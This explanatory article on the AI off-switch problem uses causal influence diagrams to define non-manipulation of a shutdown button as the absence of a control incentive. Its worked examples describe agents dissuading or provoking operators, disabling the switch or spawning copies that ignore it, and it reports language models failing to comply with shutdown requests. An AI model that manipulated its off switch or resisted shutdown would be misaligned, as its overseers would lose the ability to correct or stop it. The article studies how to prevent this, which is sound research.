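# Defining non-manipulation of an off switch as the absence of a control incentive in causal influence diagrams

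## The off-switch problem and the causal models used to state it

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that people can turn off when they want to. An off switch is easy to install, but an agent that plans ahead and can act on its surroundings may be able to influence whether anybody uses it. The agent could reassure an operator who was about to press the switch, disable the wiring, or misbehave on purpose so that somebody presses it. Such an agent might always obey its off switch and still effectively decide when people use it.

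Causal influence diagrams are graphs of an agent's decisions, its objective and the parts of the world that lie between the two. They can express formally that an agent has no reason to interfere with its off button. Roughly, an agent has a *control incentive* on the button if its decision changes its expected utility by way of the button, and the proposal is to define non-manipulation as the absence of that incentive. Defining "by way of" exactly requires some concepts from the theory of causation.

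### What the agent should and should not do

The problem took its standard form in a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with outside correction, which they take to include at least the following:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
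2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

These criteria are informal. For the narrower case of a shutdown button, the same paper also lists five conditions on the agent's utility function, the numerical score whose expected value the agent maximises. The function must give the agent reason to shut down after a press, no reason to prevent a press, and no reason to cause one. It must favour building successor agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue the task its programmers set. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five conditions. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation*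 (2025) still works from essentially this list.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the problem to three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. This version omits the requirements to repair the button and to keep successor agents obedient. The third requirement is necessary because without it, an agent that never does anything would count as a solution.

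The second clause, non-manipulation of the off switch, bans both preventing and causing shutdown requests. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, keeps the first ban but drops the second, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. That seems right for an agent that asks people to stop it before it does harm. Soares and colleagues were concerned with an agent that does harm in order to be stopped. If shutdown gives the agent enough utility and it cannot reach the button, it may do something alarming so that its programmers press it. The definition in terms of control incentives treats causing and preventing shutdown requests alike.

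The first clause is easier to test on existing systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded task sessions and scored the responses of seven current language models over 63,000 trials. Across the seven models, the rate of failure to comply was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (a benchmark of software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some models kept working even after confirming that the request's signature was genuine. In these trials the model acts only after the request has arrived, so a model that would, given the chance, talk its operators out of sending one could still score perfectly.

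The second clause is defined by incentives because penalizing specific acts leaves the incentive to manipulate in place. Soares and colleagues considered adding penalties to the utility function for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button, and rejected the idea. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers would then have a reason to search for some exotic way of shaping their beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues regard a system that runs such a search as badly designed even if the search finds nothing. They wanted an agent that never has the incentive, and checking for that requires examining what the agent would gain from its actions as well as the actions themselves.

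### Structural causal models

In a structural causal model, each variable inside the model (an *endogenous* variable) gets its value from an equation whose inputs are the variable's direct causes and one *exogenous* variable, which stands for whatever the modeller left out. The equations are deterministic, so all the chance in the model comes from a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. The model's graph has an arrow from every direct cause to its effect and must contain no loops.

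*Causality: a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, illustrates this with a lawn. Rain is exogenous and has a probability of 30%. The sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. If the sprinkler is off, the probability of green grass depends on how the sprinkler came to be off.

Someone who sees that the sprinkler is off can be certain that it is raining and that the grass will be green. If they instead turn the sprinkler off themselves, its state no longer gives any information about the weather, and the grass will be green only if it rains, which has a probability of 30%. Turning it off is an *intervention*, written do(sprinkler = off). It replaces the sprinkler's equation with the constant "off" and leaves every other equation unchanged. An intervention has effects only forward along the arrows. In the gas-grill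 example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018), pouring in kerosene and lighting it sets the flame, and so changes how the meat cooks, but doesn't change the gas level.

The third case is a *counterfactual*. If the sprinkler was running and the grass was green, would the grass have been green had the sprinkler been off? Since the sprinkler was running, it was not raining. With the same weather and the sprinkler off, the grass is not green, so the probability is 0. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: work out what the observations imply about the exogenous variables, intervene, and recompute. The actual and hypothetical worlds share their exogenous variables, here the weather, because comparing them would otherwise mean little.

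The usual notation puts the intervention in a subscript. If G is the greenness of the grass, then $G_{\text{off}}$ is its greenness when an intervention turns the sprinkler off. This kind of quantity is called a *potential response*.

The question about the button concerns one route of influence among several, so stating it requires a way to isolate the effect along a single route. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin, Pearl withholds the drug and gives each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. Any resulting change in the patient's condition is due to the aspirin. Holding the aspirin fixed would not isolate this part, because it would block the route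 being measured. Giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin at its untreated level isolates the direct effect.

This is a *nested counterfactual*, an intervention that sets one variable to the value it would have had in another hypothetical world. In the off-switch problem, the agent's action takes the place of the drug, the button B that of the aspirin, and the agent's utility U that of recovery. The nested counterfactual $U_{B_d}$ is then the utility the agent would have got if the button, and only the button, had responded as though the agent had taken action d. To compute it, we hold the exogenous variables fixed throughout and first run the model with action d to find the button's value. We then restore the agent's actual action, force the button to that value, and recompute U.

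### Adding an agent to the model

Influence diagrams, an older tool from decision analysis, have nodes for decisions and utilities, but their arrows need not be causal. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) require the arrows to be causal. Their *causal influence diagram* is a directed graph without loops that has three kinds of node: decisions, utilities, and "structure" nodes for the rest of the world. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before it decides.

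A *structural causal influence model*, or SCIM, adds to the diagram a function for every node except the decisions, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another. The agent supplies the missing functions by choosing a *policy*, a rule that sets each decision based on what the agent observes, possibly with some randomness. Given a policy, the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as they do in the lawn example. A policy is optimal if it maximises expected utility.

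*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, for causal models in general, that a diagram shows only which variables may feed into which functions, so many different models fit the same diagram. An analyst who knows only the arrows can sometimes rule out an incentive, but needs the functions and probabilities as well to establish that one is present. The diagrams are also used for problems other than off switches. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for instance, applies them to getting an AI system to report what it knows.

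*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models the shutdown problem as a SCIM with two decisions by the same agent. From here on, D1 is what the agent does before a possible press, B = 1 means that the operator presses the button, D2 is what the agent does after seeing whether the button was pressed, S indicates whether the agent has shut down, and U is the utility. (Carey and Everitt write H for the human's request and H = 0 for a request to shut down.) A causal path runs from D1 through B, D2 and S to U. B is a structure node even though a person chooses whether to press, because the decision problem under study is the agent's.

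Carey and Everitt use separate variables for the agent's decision whether to stop, D2, and whether it has shut down, S, because an agent can decide to stop without fully shutting down, or be shut down without deciding to stop. An agent that used its first move to create copies of itself that ignore the button may be unable to shut down fully, whatever it decides later. An operator can also pull the plug without waiting for the agent's decision. In their model, U is the human's utility because they ask whether the human benefits. An analysis of the agent's incentives has to use the agent's own utility for U.

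### A running example

Most of the arguments that follow use one small example. An agent is working on a task, and an operator may press its off button. The agent first chooses D1, which is to *leave* the operator alone, *dissuade* them from pressing the button, or *provoke* them into pressing it. These mirror the three options in Thornley's set-up, whose theorems concern when agents will dissuade or provoke.

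Whether the operator presses the switch depends on D1 and on an exogenous variable ε, which takes the values 1 to 10 with equal probability. ε can be thought of as the operator's state of mind, from 1 (most worried) to 10 (least worried). If the agent leaves the operator alone, the operator presses when ε is at most 5. If the agent dissuades the operator, the operator presses only when ε is 1, and if the agent provokes the operator, the operator presses when ε is at most 9.

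The agent then sees the button and chooses at D2 whether to stop or carry on. Nothing interferes with that choice in this example, so D2 determines S. The agent gets a utility U of 10 for carrying on with the button unpressed, 2 for stopping after a press, and 0 for carrying on after a press or stopping without one. Dissuading subtracts 1 from U and provoking subtracts 0.5, whatever happens next.

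The diagram therefore has the arrows D1 → B → D2 → S → U and two more directly into U. One comes from B, because the payoff for stopping or running depends on whether there was a press. The other comes from D1, because interfering reduces the payoff.

At D2 the agent does best to obey. After a press, stopping pays 2 and carrying on pays 0; without a press, carrying on pays 10 and stopping pays 0. The cost of the first move is already sunk and changes neither comparison. Everitt and colleagues state their definitions for a single decision, and a standard way to bring a problem with two decisions into that form is to fix the policy for the later one. With obedience fixed at D2, only D1 remains open:

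| D1 | Probability of a press | Cost | Agent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| dissuade | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.2 |
| provoke | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.3 |

An agent that maximises expected utility will try to dissuade the operator from pressing the off switch. If the operator presses it anyway, the agent always stops, so it satisfies Thornley's first clause but breaks the second.

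Raising the payoff for stopping, which is 2 compared with 10 for running, can remove the agent's incentive to prevent a press, but raising it too far gives the agent an incentive to cause one. Soares and colleagues proved two theorems about this payoff in a model with the same order of events (the agent acts, observes the button, and acts again). If the payoff for shutting down is low enough, the agent prefers an action that makes a press less likely to leaving things alone, even when that action carries a penalty. If the payoff is high enough, the agent accepts a penalty to make a press more likely. In the running example, if s is the payoff for stopping after a press, leaving the operator alone is worth 0.5s + 5, dissuading is worth 0.1s + 8, and provoking is worth 0.9s + 0.5. Dissuading therefore beats leaving the operator alone when s is below 7.5, and provoking beats it when s is above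 11.25.

Between those two values the agent leaves the operator alone, but only because it would lose more by interfering than it would gain. The range shrinks as the loss from interfering gets smaller. If dissuading and provoking involved no loss, the agent would dissuade for any s below 10 and provoke for any s above it. It would gain nothing from either only at exactly 10, where stopping and running are worth the same to it. A designer who relies on the range is betting that the loss from manipulation stays large, which is a poor bet for an agent that gets better at persuasion.

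The nested counterfactual separates the button's effect on the agent's utility from the utility the agent loses by dissuading the operator. In the s = 2 case, suppose that ε = 3 and the agent's policy is to leave the operator alone and then obey. The operator presses the button, the agent stops, and its utility is 2. If the agent had dissuaded this operator, the operator would not have pressed, and the agent would have carried on and received 10 − 1 = 9. The nested counterfactual changes only the button, setting it to the state it would have been in if the agent had dissuaded the operator. The agent sees that the button is unpressed and carries on, but because it has not dissuaded anyone, it loses nothing and gets 10.

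The press probabilities alone are not enough for this calculation, which also assumes that an operator with ε = 3 presses if left alone and does not press after dissuasion. Dissuasion could instead stop all the worried operators from pressing and alarm one calm operator, the one with ε = 10, into pressing. The probability of a press after dissuasion would still be 0.1, but the answers about particular operators would differ. This is why a SCIM specifies functions as well as probabilities.

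Averaged over all ten values of ε, the agent gets 6 if it leaves the operator alone, 8.2 if it dissuades the operator, and 9.2 if it leaves the operator alone but the button responds as though the agent had dissuaded them. Dissuasion therefore gains the agent 3.2 through its effect on the button and loses it 1 directly.

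## When an agent has an incentive to control the button

In the running example, dissuading the operator gains the agent 3.2 through the button and loses it 1 directly. Whether the agent has a control incentive depends only on the part that runs through the button. Everitt and colleagues define the incentive for a model with a single decision D. Before deciding, the agent observes some variables, and the values it sees make up its *decision context*, written pa. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X in that context if, for every optimal policy π*,

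$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its optimal policy. The left-hand side is what it would expect if it followed the same policy but X took the value it would have had under decision d.

This wording doesn't specify which d is meant. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier, explicit version of the definition, in which a control incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some decision context of positive probability and some alternative decision d.

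In the running example the agent observes nothing before D1, so there is only one context. Dissuading is the only optimal policy, with an expected utility of 8.2. Let d be *leave*. The agent still dissuades the operator and loses 1 by doing so, but the button behaves as if the agent had left the operator alone. The probability of a press returns to 0.5, and the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 5. Since 5 differs from 8.2, the agent has a control incentive on the button.

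Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a more intuitive version in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the button and one that affects it in every other way. Setting the second copy to *dissuade* fixes the loss at 1. If the button copy then changes from *dissuade* to *leave* to *provoke*, the agent's expected utility falls from 8.2 to 5 to 1.8. The agent has a control incentive because the button copy's setting changes its expected utility.

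### Why the definition uses an inequality

The definition requires the two sides to differ and does not specify which is larger, so it covers both preventing and causing a press. The table applies it at four values of s, the payoff for stopping after a press:

| s | Optimal D1 | Expected utility | Button as if *leave* | Button as if *dissuade* | Button as if *provoke* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | dissuade | 8.2 | 5 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
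| 9 | leave | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 10 | leave | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | provoke | 14 | 12 | 10 | 14 |

The agent has a control incentive on the button both at s = 2, where it prevents presses, and at s = 15, where it causes them.

At s = 9 the agent leaves the operator alone but still has a control incentive. If the button responded as though the agent had dissuaded the operator, the agent would get 9.9 instead of 9.5. A definition based on what the agent does would classify this agent as non-manipulative.

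Only at s = 10 does the incentive disappear. The reason is easy to see if p is the probability of a press under the agent's optimal policy and $p_d$ is the probability under decision d. Switching the button's behaviour to that of d changes the agent's expected utility by

$$(p_d - p)(s - 10).$$

The factor $(p_d - p)$ measures how much the agent's choice affects the button, and $(s - 10)$ measures how much the button affects the utility of an agent that obeys it. The agent has no control incentive if either factor is zero for every d.

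### Every optimal policy, some context

The definition requires the inequality to hold under every optimal policy, so it can fail to count manipulation when options tie. Suppose the agent has a fourth option, finishing the task before the operator can intervene, which is worth exactly 8.2 whatever happens to the button. Finishing early is then as good as dissuading. Under the policy of finishing early, the button makes no difference to the agent's utility, so the two sides of the inequality are equal for every d. The agent therefore has no control incentive under the definition, but it could still choose to dissuade and so manipulate its off switch. This happens only with an exact tie. If finishing early were worth 8.1, dissuading would be the only optimal policy and the agent would have a control incentive again. If it were worth 8.3, the agent would never dissuade.

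Contexts matter once the agent can observe something. Suppose it can read the operator's state of mind, ε, before it acts. An operator with ε = 1 presses the button whatever the agent does, and an operator with ε = 10 never presses it, so in those two contexts the agent has no influence on the button and no control incentive. When ε = 3, the agent dissuades the operator and gets 9. If the button had responded as though the agent had left this operator alone, the agent would have got 2 − 1 = 1. Under the 2020 definition, one such context is enough to give the agent a control incentive. The 2021 definition assigns the incentive to a particular context, so an analyst can say that the agent has a reason to influence worried operators but not those who have already decided.

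### Finding possible incentives in the diagram

An analyst who has only the diagram can check its paths for possible incentives. Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities for that diagram gives the agent the incentive.

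The "only if" half, called soundness, has a short proof. Suppose no directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. Then either no directed path runs from D to X, or none runs from X to a utility node, since otherwise the two paths could be joined.

- If no path leads from D to X, a different decision would leave X as it was, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every decision d and every setting ε of the exogenous variables. Forcing X to take the value it already has changes nothing, and therefore $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.
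- If no path leads from X to a utility node, forcing X to take any value at all leaves the utility unchanged, and again $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.

In both cases the two utilities are equal for every ε, so their expected values are equal and there is no control incentive. The proof doesn't assume that the policy is optimal or depend on the functions in the model, so if the path is missing, no agent in any model with that diagram has a control incentive on X.

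To prove the "if" half, completeness, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram that has the path and construct a model in which the incentive exists. Every variable on the path is 0 or 1, and each one after the decision copies the one before it. All variables off the path are fixed at 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. If X had responded as though the agent had chosen 0, X and every later variable on the path would be 0. The utility would then be 0 instead of 1, so the agent has a control incentive on X.

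In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) says that a complete criterion rules out an incentive whenever the structure of the graph makes that possible, so nobody can improve on the criterion using the arrows alone.

If the path is missing, there is no control incentive, but if it is present, there may or may not be one. The running example has the same diagram at s = 2 and at s = 10, but a control incentive only at s = 2. At s = 10 the button still affects the utility along two routes, but the effects cancel. A press lowers the payoff for carrying on from 10 to 0, and it also leads the obedient agent to stop, which brings the payoff back up to 10. The arrows don't show that these effects cancel, or how strong an incentive is. The diagram is also the same at s = 9, where the gain from a dissuaded operator's button is 0.4, compared with 3.2 at s = 2.

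### More than one decision

The analysis so far has held the agent's obedience at D2 fixed. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is a weakness, because a control incentive is defined by a hypothetical change to the environment, and a real agent (or a real person) might adapt its later choices to such a change. The assumption doesn't matter in the running example, where obeying at D2 is always best for the agent. They also consider treating the choices at D1 and D2 as one decision, which avoids the assumption but leaves an analyst unable to tell which of the agent's choices an incentive belongs to.

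The single-decision criterion can mislead when something other than the agent adapts. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, a common reinforcement learning design in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path in the diagram leads from the actor's choice through the state of the world to that score. By the criterion, the actor therefore has no control incentive on the state. It still behaves as though it had one, because the critic learns to give high scores to actions that bring about rewarding states. An operator who gradually learns how to judge an agent might have a similar effect in an off-switch problem, and a diagram that treated the operator's judgement as fixed would omit that effect. Everitt and colleagues therefore restrict the criterion to cases in which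 nothing else in the system adapts to the intervention in question.

### Wanting control and having it

The definition replaced an older one that ignored what the agent is able to do. Since the 1980s, decision analysts have used the term *value of control* for what a decision-maker would gain by being able to set a variable directly. X has positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}],$$

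where $g^X$ is any new function for X that uses the same inputs as the old one. In effect the agent gets to rewrite the rule by which X comes about. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, adopted this condition as their definition of an *intervention incentive*, and proved a graphical criterion for it. The diagram must have a directed path from X to a utility node after the analyst has deleted the arrows from any observations that the agent can ignore at no loss. The path doesn't have to start at the agent's decision.

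As a result, agents can have intervention incentives on things they cannot influence. The 2019 paper itself notes that people may wish gravity were weaker but can do nothing about it. Carey and colleagues object that, by this definition, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, whether or not any of its moves could bring that about. They conclude that the 2019 definition overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour. Their control incentive still requires X to affect the agent's utility, but also requires that the agent's decision can change X. The nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$ combines the two requirements because it allows X to take only the values that some available decision would give it.

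A sealed button shows the difference. Suppose the operator presses it with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. At s = 2 the agent's best option is to leave the operator alone, for an expected utility of 6. If the agent could rewrite the button's rule so that it was never pressed, it would get 10. The button therefore has positive value of control, and by the 2019 definition the agent has an incentive to intervene on it. But the agent has no control incentive, because none of its decisions would change whether the button is pressed.

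Value of control can also err in the opposite direction by missing a control incentive, and for an off switch this is the more dangerous error. Suppose an agent can always talk the operator out of pressing the button, at no loss to itself. It already gets 10, the most that any button could give it, so it would gain nothing from being able to set the button directly. Value of control measures only what an agent would gain from more control, so it is zero here even though the agent already fully controls its off switch. But the agent would get 6 rather than 10 if the button behaved as though the agent had left the operator alone, so it does have a control incentive.

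The older measure is still useful because a diagram is usually an approximation, and agents sometimes find influences that it omits. Everitt and colleagues mention that a carefully chosen sequence of moves can make the game *Super Mario* run arbitrary code, which in principle would allow an agent to rewrite its own reward. If a button that the agent supposedly cannot influence has positive value of control, the agent would gain from any flaw that let it set the button.

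The word "instrumental" was added after Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, criticised the 2020 work because an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it. The 2020 authors agreed and said they now preferred "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish control that serves the agent's objective from control that is a side effect.

### Removing a path by changing the objective

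Everitt and colleagues illustrate the graphical criterion with a system that recommends posts on a social media site. The system has a model of the user's original opinions, chooses which posts to show, and gets utility from the user's clicks. The posts affect the clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Because a directed path runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to the clicks, the diagram admits a control incentive on those opinions. The system might learn to stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

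The original opinions also affect the clicks, so the diagram admits positive value of control for them. But it admits no control incentive on them, because they are settled before the system chooses its posts and no path leads from that decision to them.

The path through the influenced opinions can hardly be broken between the posts and the opinions, because people's opinions respond to what they read. Everitt and colleagues instead break it between the opinions and the utility. In their redesign, the system earns utility from the clicks that a separately trained model predicts based on the user's original opinions, rather than from actual clicks. The arrow from posts to influenced opinions remains, but no path leads from those opinions to the utility, so by the soundness proof there can be no control incentive on them. The system still has a control incentive on the predicted clicks, which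 makes it recommend posts that people like.

A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* gives an example of how the new objective changes the system's choice. The system picks a sequence of five posts, each of which the user reaches by clicking a link. The user has a 50% chance of clicking any link to a cat post and a 40% chance of clicking the first link to a panda post. Reading one panda post makes the user so fond of pandas that they click every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore yield 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, whereas five cat posts yield about 0.97, so a system that maximises actual clicks will show pandas. The redesigned system instead predicts clicks as if the user's opinions kept their original values. The chance of a click on each panda link then stays at 40%, and the predicted total for five panda posts is about 0.66, so the system shows cats.

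The redesign works only if the predictions are about the original user. A model trained on people who had already read a string of panda posts would include the change of opinion in its predictions, so the incentive would return in another form. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered individually. Carey and colleagues caution more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy could lead to the same decisions.

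### Why an off switch lies on such a path

The off-switch diagram has the same structure as the recommender's, with the button in place of the user's opinions. To rule out a control incentive from the graph alone, a designer would have to break the path either between D1 and the button or between the button and the utility.

If the path from the agent's decision to the button were broken, nothing the agent does would affect whether the operator presses it, as with a switch on a timer. But people want an off switch so that they can use it when an agent behaves badly, and the agent can influence an operator who responds to its behaviour. Designers can block some routes of influence, for instance by keeping the agent away from the wiring. Blocking the route through the agent's behaviour would defeat most of the switch's purpose.

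Breaking the path from the button to the agent's utility is no easier while that utility comes from the agent's task. A press that interrupts the task changes how much of it gets done, which changes the utility. A button that had no effect on the task would hardly work as an off switch.

If pressing the button interrupts the task and the agent can affect whether it is pressed, then in the natural diagram of the problem the button lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on the button, and the designer has two remaining ways to prevent one.

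One way to remove the incentive is to change the objective, as in the recommender example, so that the agent's utility no longer depends on how the button responds to its actions. *Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives* (2022) develops this into a general training method. The other way is to leave the path in place and balance the payoffs, so that a press makes no difference to the agent's expected utility. In the running example, the payoffs balance at s = 10, but only while carrying on is also worth 10. If the task went well and carrying on became worth 12, a payoff of 10 for stopping would again give the agent an incentive to prevent a press. If carrying on were worth only 8, the same payoff would give it an incentive to cause one. A designer who relies on balance has to keep adjusting the payoff for stopping to match the value of carrying on.

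## Why an agent that obeys the button can gain by steering it

The agent in the running example stops whenever it sees a press, but it also talks the operator out of pressing. If an agent responds to its button, a press changes what happens next, so the agent may gain by influencing whether one occurs. Making this argument precise requires a second kind of incentive, which concerns what an agent responds to.

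### Response incentives

An agent has a *response incentive* on a variable X if every optimal policy changes the agent's decision D under some intervention on X. Carey and colleagues define it with potential responses. For every optimal policy, there must be some value x and some setting ε of the exogenous variables such that

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

Here $D_x$ is the agent's decision when an intervention sets X to x.

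In the running example, suppose ε = 3 and D1 is fixed at *dissuade*, leaving D2 as the only decision. The operator doesn't press the button, and the agent carries on. If an intervention presses the button, the agent stops. Every optimal policy responds this way, so the agent has a response incentive on the button at D2.

Some response incentives are unwelcome. For example, counterfactual fairness, a standard for automated decisions, requires that a decision not respond causally to attributes such as race or gender. But designers want an agent to respond to an off button, and Everitt and colleagues mention this as a case where a response incentive may be desirable. Without one, at least one optimal policy ignores the button, and the agent's objective gives it no reason to choose an obedient policy instead.

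A response incentive is weaker than obedience, because the definition requires the agent's decision to change in response to the button but doesn't specify how. An agent that carried on after a press and stopped without one would also satisfy it. The incentive can also disappear while the payoffs stay the same. If the agent could always dissuade the human from pressing the button, it would never see a press, and ignoring presses would score as well as obeying them.

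### Which observations matter

The *value of information* of an observation is the expected utility that an agent gains by seeing it before deciding. Suppose the agent leaves the operator alone and s = 2. If it can see the button at D2, its expected utility is 6. If it can't, its best policy is to carry on whether or not the button is pressed, which gives 5, so seeing the button is worth 1. If the agent dissuades the operator instead, presses are rare and seeing the button is worth only 0.2 (8.2 compared with 8).

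Some observations are worthless in every model with a given diagram. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and reads a newspaper that tells him nothing useful about it. The test for such observations uses *d-separation*, a rule for reading off a graph whether one variable can carry information about another once the values of certain others are known. Information can travel along a path in either direction, whichever way the arrows point, unless something blocks it:

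- In a chain X → W → Y or a fork X ← W → Y, knowing W blocks the path.
- In a collider X → W ← Y, the path is blocked to begin with. Knowing W, or anything downstream of W, opens it.

Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. An observation is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the agent's other observations together d-separate it from every utility node that the decision can affect.

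Suppose that at D2 the agent sees the button, remembers its first move, and can also read the operator's mood M. M is the ε of the running example, now drawn as a node with arrows into B and D2. The chain M → B → U is blocked because the agent knows B. On the path M → B ← D1 → U, B is a collider, so seeing the button opens the path. An agent that had forgotten its first move could then learn about it from the mood. For example, if an operator with ε = 9 presses the button, the agent must have provoked them. Remembering D1 blocks the path again. All the other paths are blocked too, so the mood is nonrequisite. The button is requisite because it has an arrow directly into U.

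The *minimal reduction* of a diagram is what remains after deleting the arrows into the decision from all nonrequisite observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. In the example, the arrow M → D2 disappears, but the path M → B → D2 remains, since a worried operator presses the button and the agent responds to the press. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on the mood, even though the mood has no value of information once the agent has seen the button.

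### How obedience opens a route for control

The graphical criteria for response incentives and control incentives together imply a conflict. The argument is a derivation from the theorems of Everitt and colleagues, not a theorem that they state:

1. Designers want the agent to have a response incentive on B at D2. By the response criterion, the minimal reduction must then contain a directed path from B to D2. In the simplest case this is the arrow B → D2.
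2. That arrow survives the reduction only if B carries information about a utility node that D2 can affect. A directed path must therefore run from D2 to U.
3. The agent's earlier behaviour can influence the operator, so a directed path runs from D1 to B.
4. Joining these gives D1 → B → D2 → U, with S between D2 and U.
5. Filling in an optimal policy for D2 leaves D1 as the only decision. The arrow B → D2 remains, because a response incentive means that every optimal policy uses the button. The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on B at D1.

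The argument assumes that the same utility guides both decisions. If the effects of D2 didn't count towards the score for D1, the path in step 4 would not end at a utility node used to score D1.

As before, the path makes a control incentive possible, not certain. Response incentives and control incentives can occur together or separately:

| Payoff for stopping after a press | Response incentive at D2 | Control incentive at D1 |
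|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | no | yes |
| s = 2 | yes | yes |
| s = 10 | yes | no |
| s = 2, but D1 cannot affect the button | yes | no |

Obedience and non-manipulation are therefore compatible, as at s = 10, but a designer can't establish this from the graph if the agent obeys for the sake of its utility and can influence the operator. At s = 0 the agent has no reason to obey, since stopping and carrying on both give it a utility of 0 after a press. It still has a control incentive, because a press lowers its utility by 10 whatever it does at D2. This effect runs along the direct arrow from B to U.

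### The off-switch game

That direct arrow exists because the designer wrote the button into the agent's payoffs. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a reason to obey that doesn't depend on putting the button there. The agent maximises the human's utility without knowing exactly what it is, and it treats a press as evidence that its plan is bad for the human. The game is an instance of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), in which a machine assists a person whose preferences it has to infer from what they do.

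In a causal influence diagram of this idea, the human's preferences L have arrows into both the button B and the utility U, and no arrow runs from B to U. The button is informative because of the fork B ← L → U. If the agent already knows L, that knowledge blocks the fork, so the button becomes nonrequisite and the response incentive disappears.

The only directed path from B to U now runs through the agent's response to the button. If the agent ignored the button, pressing it would have no effect on the utility and the diagram would rule out a control incentive, but obeying the button restores the path.

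In the game, the agent has a proposed action and three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; announce the action and wait; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or presses the switch. The human knows V, the action's value to them, and a rational human presses the switch exactly when V is negative.

Suppose the agent believes that V is 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human stops the action in the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

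$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[V \mid V>0]\Pr(V>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-V \mid V<0]\Pr(V<0)\}.$$

In the example, this is the smaller of 7 and 3. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could either help or harm. The reasoning is the same as for value of information, where a free observation can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which beats acting at once only when e is below 0.3. An agent that is certain the action is worth 10 gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by waiting, so any chance of error leads it to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

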